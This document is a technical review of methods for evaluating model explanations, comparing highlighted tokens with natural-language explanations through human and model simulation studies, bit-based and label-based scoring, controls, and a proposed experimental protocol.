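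Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question. For example, after GPT-4 mentioned a programme providing free school lunches to eligible students, a participant could work out its answer about guaranteed lunches. In other cases, a plausible detail misled people. One participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The study did not test highlights, so it cannot show whether highlights would have raised confidence less or accuracy more.

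### Reading time and prior belief

If one format takes longer to read, giving people the same number of examples also gives them more study time with that format. Suppose a highlight takes 10 seconds to study and a sentence takes 20. In ten minutes, a person could study 60 reviews with highlights but only 30 with sentences. If time were fixed, the highlight group would see 30 more of the classifier's labels, which are useful even without explanations. Hase and Bansal fixed the number of examples and let people read at their own pace, but noted that one could control exposure time instead. Running the comparison both ways would show whether the ranking of the formats depends on which one is fixed, time or number of examples.

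Explanations in the same format can take different amounts of time to use. On a screen, González and colleagues' workers took a median of 16.1 seconds per question with a whole paragraph of evidence and 10.4 seconds with a single sentence. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, at 77.6% with the paragraph and 74.7% with the sentence. When workers had to listen to the evidence, and so couldn't skim or easily go back, they scored lower with the paragraph (70.4%) than with the sentence (75.6%). Feldhus and colleagues did not report reading times, but their participants found the template sentences much quicker to use than GPT-3.5's.

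The time available also affects how much people need an explanation. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Participants often read the evidence and ignored the model's output. The researchers then asked instead whether to use the model's verdict, and allowed five minutes per claim.

Prior belief is harder to control. People who know the correct label tend to expect the model to give it, even when an explanation suggests otherwise. In Feldhus and colleagues' study, participants predicted the classifier's output less accurately when the classifier was wrong, whatever the format. Their accuracy fell by about 9 points with GPT-3.5's sentences on film reviews and 27 points with the extracted words. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to belief bias.

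Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, which keeps people from scoring well on their own judgement alone but makes the test less like everyday use, where it is sensible to expect an accurate model to be right. Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect predictions keeps both kinds of information. How hard the mistakes are to spot also matters. Bansal and colleagues found that highlights improved decisions when the model was wrong on book reviews, but not on beer reviews. Most people could spot the book review mistakes without help, and the researchers suggest that this taught participants to rely less on the model.

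### When can a model stand in for a person?

Human studies are slow and expensive, so *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes screening explanations with models first. For each explanation method, the researchers train a model, called an agent, on the information participants would receive and the answers they would have to give. If the agent cannot answer new questions accurately, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

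In one test, agents and people had to predict whether a model's output would rise if an input feature increased. Agents scored 93% to 100% with LIME, depending on how many examples they had trained on, but no more than 65% with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, or without explanations. The 20 people in each condition averaged 69% with LIME, 41% with SHAP and 49% without explanations. The agents' scores correctly predicted that LIME would be the only useful method of those tested, but greatly overestimated how well people would do with it. In a second test, on finding errors in a model's training data, the two methods that worked best for agents also worked best for people.

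A third result, that agents ranked LIME above another method and above no explanation, is less convincing than it looks. The order matches Hase and Bansal's results with people for tables of personal data, but the agents saw explanations of the test items, which people in the forward test did not. The human figures also combine the forward and counterfactual tests.

Chen and colleagues intend agents to narrow down the options for a human study, not replace it. They warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people, and they leave out how an explanation is presented. Leaving this out is a serious problem for comparing formats, because an agent that receives importance scores as a list of numbers will do equally well whether people would see them as colours or in a table. The agent also doesn't have a person's difficulty remembering 16 examples.

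Language models can read the same sentences as people but respond to them differently. In Hong and Roth's January study, explanations improved predictions by an average of about 30 points for a weaker language model, about 15 for a stronger one, and 2 for people. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The models could apparently decline to guess, and the weaker one's score of only 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question before seeing explanations suggests that unanswered questions counted as errors. On the questions that people also answered, a language model agreed with them about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

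## How would learning-based evaluation have to change to compare the two formats?

Withholding explanations at test time works for either format, but the learning procedures, quota and controls in learning-based evaluation all require the explanations to be highlights. Comparing highlights with natural-language explanations would mean replacing all three. The choice of student comes first, because every later measurement depends on it.

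### How can a student learn from both formats?

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three roles for an explanation. It can be a target that the student learns to produce, an input that the student reads while predicting, or a prior that steers the student towards certain solutions. Multitask learning uses a highlight as a target, and attention regularisation uses it as a prior. A natural-language explanation can easily be a target or an input, but it is harder to use as a prior, because someone has to decide what a sentence like "the tedious plot outweighs the photography" implies about the student's weights.

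The simplest way to evaluate both formats with the same procedure is to turn every explanation into a text target, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* did with its trained students. This probably favours prose, since highlights put into words hardly helped those students.

Prose doesn't always help as a training target either. Hase and Bansal reviewed four earlier studies that trained models to write explanations alongside their answers, none of which found an improvement in accuracy. They thought it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on its answers. Those studies measured accuracy rather than agreement with a teacher. The later 15-point gain from Llama-3's chains of thought shows that text targets can work, at least when the text is step-by-step reasoning.

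A second design gives each format its own learning method. Highlights could keep attention regularisation, and prose could use the retrieval method that Hase and Bansal propose. To predict the label y of a new input x, their student searches the explanations of its training examples, reads the k most relevant ones and averages the resulting predictions:

p(y | x) = Σ_{e ∈ top k} p(y | x, e) p(e | x)

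Here p(e | x) is the weight that the retrieval model gives to explanation e. The student never retrieves the explanation of the item it is predicting, so the method complies with the ban on explanations of test items.

Hase and Bansal tested the method on an artificial task. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers that starts with an index and an indicator. The index stands for two pairs of integers, the indicator selects one pair, and the label depends on which member of that pair occurs more often in the sequence. The explanation lists the index and both pairs. With 5,000 training examples and no explanations, a student got less than 65% of the labels right. Retrieved explanations raised this to over 98%, while training on 50,000 examples without explanations gave only 87%.

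The method did not significantly improve accuracy on any of three real datasets. On e-SNLI with 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 85.5% without explanations and 86.0% with them. Hase and Bansal list six conditions for success and suggest that these datasets fail at least one. For example, explanations of one input must be relevant to others, and an easily computed feature must link them. When they removed the index from the artificial inputs, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%. Film reviews have no index, so a retrieval model may not find an explanation of the classifier's reaction to "unfortunately" in a review of a war film when the word next occurs in a review of a comedy.

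The third design is an in-context student, a language model that reads examples in its prompt and needs no training. Mills and colleagues used one for simulation. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used the same design to improve the student's own answers. Its method, AMPLIFY, adds a template sentence to each example in the prompt. The sentence names five highlighted words and describes them as important clues for predicting the correct label. Averaged over seven tasks, AMPLIFY raised GPT-3's accuracy from 56.8% to 67.2% and GPT-3.5's from 60.8% to 72.7%. With human-written chains of thought in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 58.0% and GPT-3.5 reached 62.9%.

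The prompts contained different examples as well as different explanation formats, so the apparent advantage over prose may not be due to the highlights. AMPLIFY selects examples that the large model got wrong and that a small proxy model got wrong with high confidence. With randomly selected examples, it scored 59.3% and 62.0%, about the same as the human prose. The results also don't measure simulation, because the highlighted words come from the proxy model, a version of GPT-2, but the score counts correct answers.

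*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested prose in a similar way, again measuring correct answers. LLaMA-65B wrote explanations for examples in the prompt of a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, which then answered new questions that came without explanations. Over five rounds, each adding two examples, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. With unexplained examples it rose to 59%, so the explanations contributed less than half of the improvement.

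Using an in-context student probably gives prose an advantage, because the student learned to interpret sentences in pretraining and because a list of highlighted words omits their positions in the text. An in-context student is also limited to a few examples, so it may miss weak patterns that a trained student would learn from thousands of masks.

| Student design | How it uses a highlight | How it uses prose | Format it probably favours |
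|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text target | writes a template sentence | writes the explanation | prose |
| Separate methods | attention regularisation | retrieves past explanations | highlights, for now |
| In-context | reads a list of words | reads the explanation | prose |

Highlights come out ahead in the second row only because attention regularisation has improved results on real text and retrieving prose has not, so a better method for prose could change that.

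### Keeping a poor method from looking like a poor explanation

A student can fail to use even a good explanation, so the student's accuracy may be higher with a less precise one. In one version of Hase and Bansal's artificial task, the explanation named only the two integers that mattered, while the usual explanation also named an irrelevant pair. Accuracy was about 75% with the more precise explanation and over 99% with the usual one. Hase and Bansal suspect that, in the more precise version, the student could not distinguish the explanation's two integers from the rest of the sequence.

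With 1,000 training examples, joining several explanations into one text scored 9.3 points higher than processing them separately and averaging the results, but by 5,000 examples the two approaches did equally well. Training failed completely when the retrieval model and the classifier learned together from the start.

*Learning to Scaffold*, by Fernandes and colleagues, offers a systematic way to tune such a system. The researchers wanted to improve highlights themselves, by adjusting an attribution method until students learned as much as possible from it. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

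θ*(φ) = argmin_θ E_train[ L_sim(θ) + β L_expl(θ, φ) ]

φ* = argmin_φ E_held-out[ L_sim(θ*(φ)) ]

In the inner problem, the student learns its parameters θ from the teacher's outputs and highlights. L_sim is the student's loss in predicting the outputs, L_expl is the mismatch between the student's highlights and the teacher's, and β is the weight on L_expl. In the outer problem, the attribution method's settings φ are tuned so that the trained student predicts the teacher's outputs more accurately on held-out inputs, for which it gets no explanations.

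The attribution method in this study combines the teacher's attention heads, and φ sets each head's weight. The text classifier had 48 heads, and the optimisation gave many of them a weight of zero. Training a new student for every candidate φ would take too long, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate between training the student for one step and moving φ in the direction that would have made the student's next step more useful.

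The table compares the optimised highlights with the best of five fixed attribution methods. The scores for film reviews and images are simulation accuracies. For translation quality, where the teacher outputs a number, the scores are correlations between the student's predictions and the teacher's outputs.

| Task | Training examples | No explanations | Best fixed method | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
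| Film reviews | 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Images | 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Images | 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Translation quality | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

Optimisation helped most on film reviews with few examples, where it scored almost 7 points higher than the best fixed method. The advantage was small in most other settings, but the result for 500 film reviews shows that testing highlights with a standard attribution method can greatly underestimate how much they can teach.

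Comparing optimised highlights with ordinary prose would be unfair. Optimising prose in the same way is difficult, because the method needs an explanation that can change by tiny amounts, and a sentence changes by whole words. Fernandes and colleagues optimised only attention-based highlights and left other kinds of explanation to future work. A sentence optimised for one student might also turn into a private code, as Treviso and Martins' messages apparently did.

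The nearest equivalent for prose is to prompt the explainer with examples of explanations that have helped a particular student. Saha and colleagues showed LLaMA-65B human explanations that had corrected a smaller student model's wrong answers. LLaMA-65B's new explanations then raised the student's accuracy by a further 2.4 points, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). An experimenter could adapt the explanations to the student in both formats or in neither, but adapting only one would bias the comparison.

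A safer use of the two-level method is to leave the explanations alone and tune how the student learns from them. Let h stand for settings such as the learning rate and the weight of the explanation loss, and let e be the fixed explanations:

h*(e) = argmin_h E_held-out[ L_sim(θ*(h, e)) ]

Fernandes and colleagues set β by hand to 5 for attention-based highlights and 0.2 for gradient-based ones, because smaller values worked better for gradients. A single value would have put one type at a disadvantage. The settings that suit highlights and prose may differ even more, so each format and every control should get the same number of tuning trials. The final test inputs must be separate from those used for tuning.

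In the translation task, changing a single setting reversed the effect of the highlights. With 4,200 examples, fixed attention highlights averaged over all layers raised the correlation from 0.772 to 0.819 when the sparsemax function normalised the weights of the attention heads, but lowered it to 0.735 with the more common softmax function. The teacher's highlights were a plain average over heads, so they should have been the same in both cases, and apparently only the way the student learned from them had changed.

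Testing the student on an artificial teacher with a known rule would help to interpret a score of zero. The experimenter could write a program that labels a review negative whenever it contains "tedious" but not "gripping", then explain its decisions in both formats. If a student cannot learn this rule from correct sentences, its failure to learn from sentences about a real classifier is only weak evidence that those sentences are poor explanations.

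### Counting the gain in labels

A gain in percentage points is hard to compare across students, because going from 70% to 72% may take a few dozen more examples and going from 95% to 97% may take thousands. One alternative is to count how many extra labelled examples would have produced the same improvement. Let A_E(n) be the simulation accuracy after n explained examples, and let n_0(a) be the number of unexplained examples needed to reach accuracy a. Then

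labels saved = n_0(A_E(n)) − n

Pruthi and colleagues' results for human highlights on film reviews illustrate the calculation.

| Training reviews | No explanations | Attention regularisation | Multitask learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 84.0% | 82.5% |

With attention regularisation, training on 600 highlighted reviews gave 81.5% accuracy, slightly more than the 81.1% from 1,200 reviews without highlights, so the highlights saved at least 600 labels. With multitask learning, the same 600 highlights saved none. Multitask learning reached 80.0% with 900 highlighted reviews. If accuracy rises evenly between the measured points, a student trained without highlights would need about 1,040 reviews to match that, a saving of about 140 labels.

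This unit means the same for highlights and prose. It also suits human students, since one group can study 20 explained reviews while other groups study 20, 30 or 40 unexplained ones. But it becomes unstable where the unaided student's accuracy levels off. In the main sentiment experiment, the unaided BERT-base student scored 93.6% with 4,000 examples and 94.9% with 8,000. In that range, an error of 0.3 points in accuracy shifts the estimated saving by roughly 900 labels. If explanations raise a student's accuracy above any level it can reach without them, the saving has no finite value.

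### Counting the gain in bits

A second unit is the number of bits needed to transmit the teacher's labels one after another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe such a code with two people, Alice and Bob. Both start with the same model and the same inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the first label using a code based on the model's predictions, so a label that the model considers probable takes few bits. Both then train their copies on that label in exactly the same way, and Alice sends the next one. The total is the sequential, or "prequential", code length:

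L = Σ_i −log2 p(ŷ_i | x_i, θ_{i−1})

Here θ_{i−1} is the student's parameters after training on the first i − 1 examples, and ŷ_i is the teacher's label for input x_i. A student that learns quickly has a short code because it soon assigns high probability to most of the teacher's labels.

To evaluate explanations, an experimenter would compute this length for two students. Both learn from each label after predicting it, and one also gets the explanation at that point. The bits saved are

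bits saved = L_without − L_with

The student sees the explanation of an input only after predicting its label, so the explanation cannot reveal that label. It can save bits only on later inputs.

In an invented example, the students predict four blocks of 100 labels and learn after each block.

| Block | Loss without explanations | Loss with explanations | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 bits per label | 1.0 bits per label | 0 |
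| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Total | 260 bits | 215 bits | 45 |

The explanations save 45 bits in transmitting the labels. If they are 20-token highlights of film reviews, at 90 bits each, the 400 highlights take 36,000 bits to transmit, which is 800 times the saving. (The last 100 arrive too late to affect any prediction.) Highlights are therefore not a practical way to compress the labels, but the comparison shows how little of an explanation's message length needs to be useful for predicting the teacher.

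If a student drew perfect inferences, explanations could improve its later predictions only by narrowing down F, the function the teacher computes. The expected saving therefore could not exceed the information about F that the explanations provided as they arrived. Unlike the exact conditional information about a single label, the saving can be positive when the teacher is deterministic, because the student can still be uncertain about F.

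Donoway and colleagues use the code to measure how much a model learns from its training data. They define excess description length (EDL) as the code length minus what the same number of new labels would cost with the fully trained model:

EDL = L − n L_test

Here L_test is the trained model's average loss on new inputs. Suppose it is 0.35 bits for the student without explanations and 0.28 for the student with them. Their EDLs are 260 − 140 = 120 bits and 215 − 112 = 103 bits. The student with explanations predicts better after training but has the lower EDL, so EDL alone would be a misleading score for explanations. It is more useful for breaking down the 45-bit reduction (260 − 215). The lower final loss accounts for 28 bits (0.07 bits for each of 400 labels), and a smaller excess over the final loss during training accounts for 17.

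Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens, because a student that has to write its answers in a particular format quickly learns the format, which shortens the code without showing any knowledge of the task. Under this rule, a student that writes both a label and an explanation would be scored only on the label. Otherwise, prose would add far more to the code length than highlights do.

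They also show that EDL should be about zero when labels are random, however long the training lasts. An experimenter could shuffle the teacher's labels among the inputs and check that explanations no longer save any bits. If they still do, explanations of the test items may be leaking into the predictions, or the explanations may be keeping the student from becoming overconfident.

Rules that rarely apply count for little when measured in bits. If a sentence explains how the classifier treats "unfortunately", and the word occurs in 2% of reviews, saving a full bit on each of those reviews adds up to only 8 bits over 400 labels. That weighting is reasonable for measuring everyday prediction, but someone looking for rare, serious errors would need a test set in which those errors are more common.

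The code length also depends on the student, the training procedure and the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the procedure fixed in a comparison and using either the same order or an average over several orders. Two formats that need different learning methods cannot fully share a procedure, so each method still needs tuning even though bits provide a common unit.

### Which controls would separate the teacher from the task?

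An explanation can help a student by describing the teacher, by teaching the task, or by adding a training signal that stabilizes a weak student. The last effect appeared when random highlights improved a BiLSTM. Four controls would help distinguish these benefits, and each needs a version in both formats.

| Control | Highlight version | Prose version |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's explanations | a different classifier's highlights for the same label | a different model's reason for the same label |
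| Shuffled explanations | highlights from another review with the same label | the sentence from another review with the same label |
| Label restatement | a mark whose position depends only on the label | "The review is negative." |
| General knowledge | words from a standard list of opinion words | advice on how reviewers express opinions |

Another model's explanations are the most important control, because they can contain everything except information about this particular teacher. They must support the same label the teacher gave, or the student will learn from explanations for a different answer. This is easy in prose, since a model can be asked to justify any label. It is also possible with highlights. Krishna and colleagues calculated attribution scores for the correct label even when the proxy model had predicted another one, and an experimenter could likewise calculate them for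 the teacher's label when that label is wrong.

The difference between the two gains is evidence about the teacher. In another invented example, the teacher's sentences save 45 bits and another model's save 40, while the teacher's highlights save 30 and the other model's save 18. Prose is more useful to the student overall, but 12 bits of the gain from highlights are specific to the teacher, compared with 5 bits for prose. These differences probably understate what the student learns about the teacher, because models trained on similar data share many habits, and the other model's explanations will describe some of them.

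Shuffling explanations between reviews affects the two formats differently. A sentence moved from one negative review to another still links "tedious" with a negative label, but a mask moved to another review marks whatever tokens are in those positions. For students that take highlights as text, an experimenter can avoid this by moving the highlighted words instead of their positions. For students that need a mask, the shuffled highlight is close to a random one, and the list of opinion words is a better match for the information left in the shuffled sentence.

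The general-knowledge prose must come from a writer who has not seen the teacher's outputs. Another version of this control would use explanations from an untrained copy of the student, which can contain only information the student already had. When Saha and colleagues tried something similar, the smaller model's accuracy fell as they added examples with its own explanations, but those examples also contained its own answers, some of them presumably wrong. In a simulation test, the labels should still come from the teacher.

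### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal. It combines methods from the studies above, which have tested some of its parts but not the whole.

1. Choose one teacher and draw the training inputs at random, using the same inputs for both formats. In AMPLIFY, the choice of examples mattered more than the difference between highlights and human prose.
2. Produce highlights and sentences for every input at three or more message lengths, along with the four controls at similar lengths.
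3. Choose students from all three designs and from at least two model families. Check on an artificial teacher that each student can learn from both formats, and give every format and control the same number of tuning trials.
4. Present the training inputs in blocks. Record the probability that the student gives to each of the teacher's labels, then show it the labels and explanations for that block. Repeat this with several orders of the inputs.
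5. Measure the final simulation accuracy on new inputs without explanations, with separate results for the teacher's correct and incorrect outputs.
6. For each student, plot the bits saved against message length, first relative to no explanations and then relative to another model's explanations. Report the labels saved as well, where the unaided learning curve is steep enough.
7. Repeat the main comparison with people, keeping study time equal.

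The full design requires 930 runs before any tuning. Two formats at three lengths, each with its own explanations and four controls, make 30 conditions, and the student without explanations makes 31. Each condition is run with six students and five orders. Running the controls at only one length would reduce the total to 450 runs.

Which format saves more bits may well depend on the student. If sentences save more for an in-context student and highlights save more for a student with attention regularisation, both sets of explanations contain usable information, and the students differ in what they can extract. A saving well above the controls is good evidence that the information is there, but a small saving is much weaker evidence that it is missing, because another student might still extract it.

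If the ranking of the two formats reverses when the same model is tested under two learning methods, the methods caused the reversal. If it reverses between a small and a large model under the same method, the cause is more likely their difference in ability. Hase and Bansal expect two opposing trends as language models improve. Explanations will add less to what the models have already learned, but the models will become better at interpreting them. Better interpretation would probably help more with natural-language explanations than with highlighted tokens. If a reversal disappears when another model's explanations serve as the baseline, it came from differences in how much the students needed to learn about the task and had little to do with the teacher.

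Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over a varied set of students, which is sensible when the students roughly agree. When some students favor prose and others favor highlights, the average depends on which students are in the set. Suppose prose leads by 20 bits for every student that reads text and trails by 20 bits for every student that uses a mask. Prose then leads by an average of 10 bits in a set of three text readers and one mask user, but trails by 10 bits in a set of one text reader and three mask users. In such cases, evaluators should keep the results separate and choose between the formats based on the students that most resemble the intended readers.
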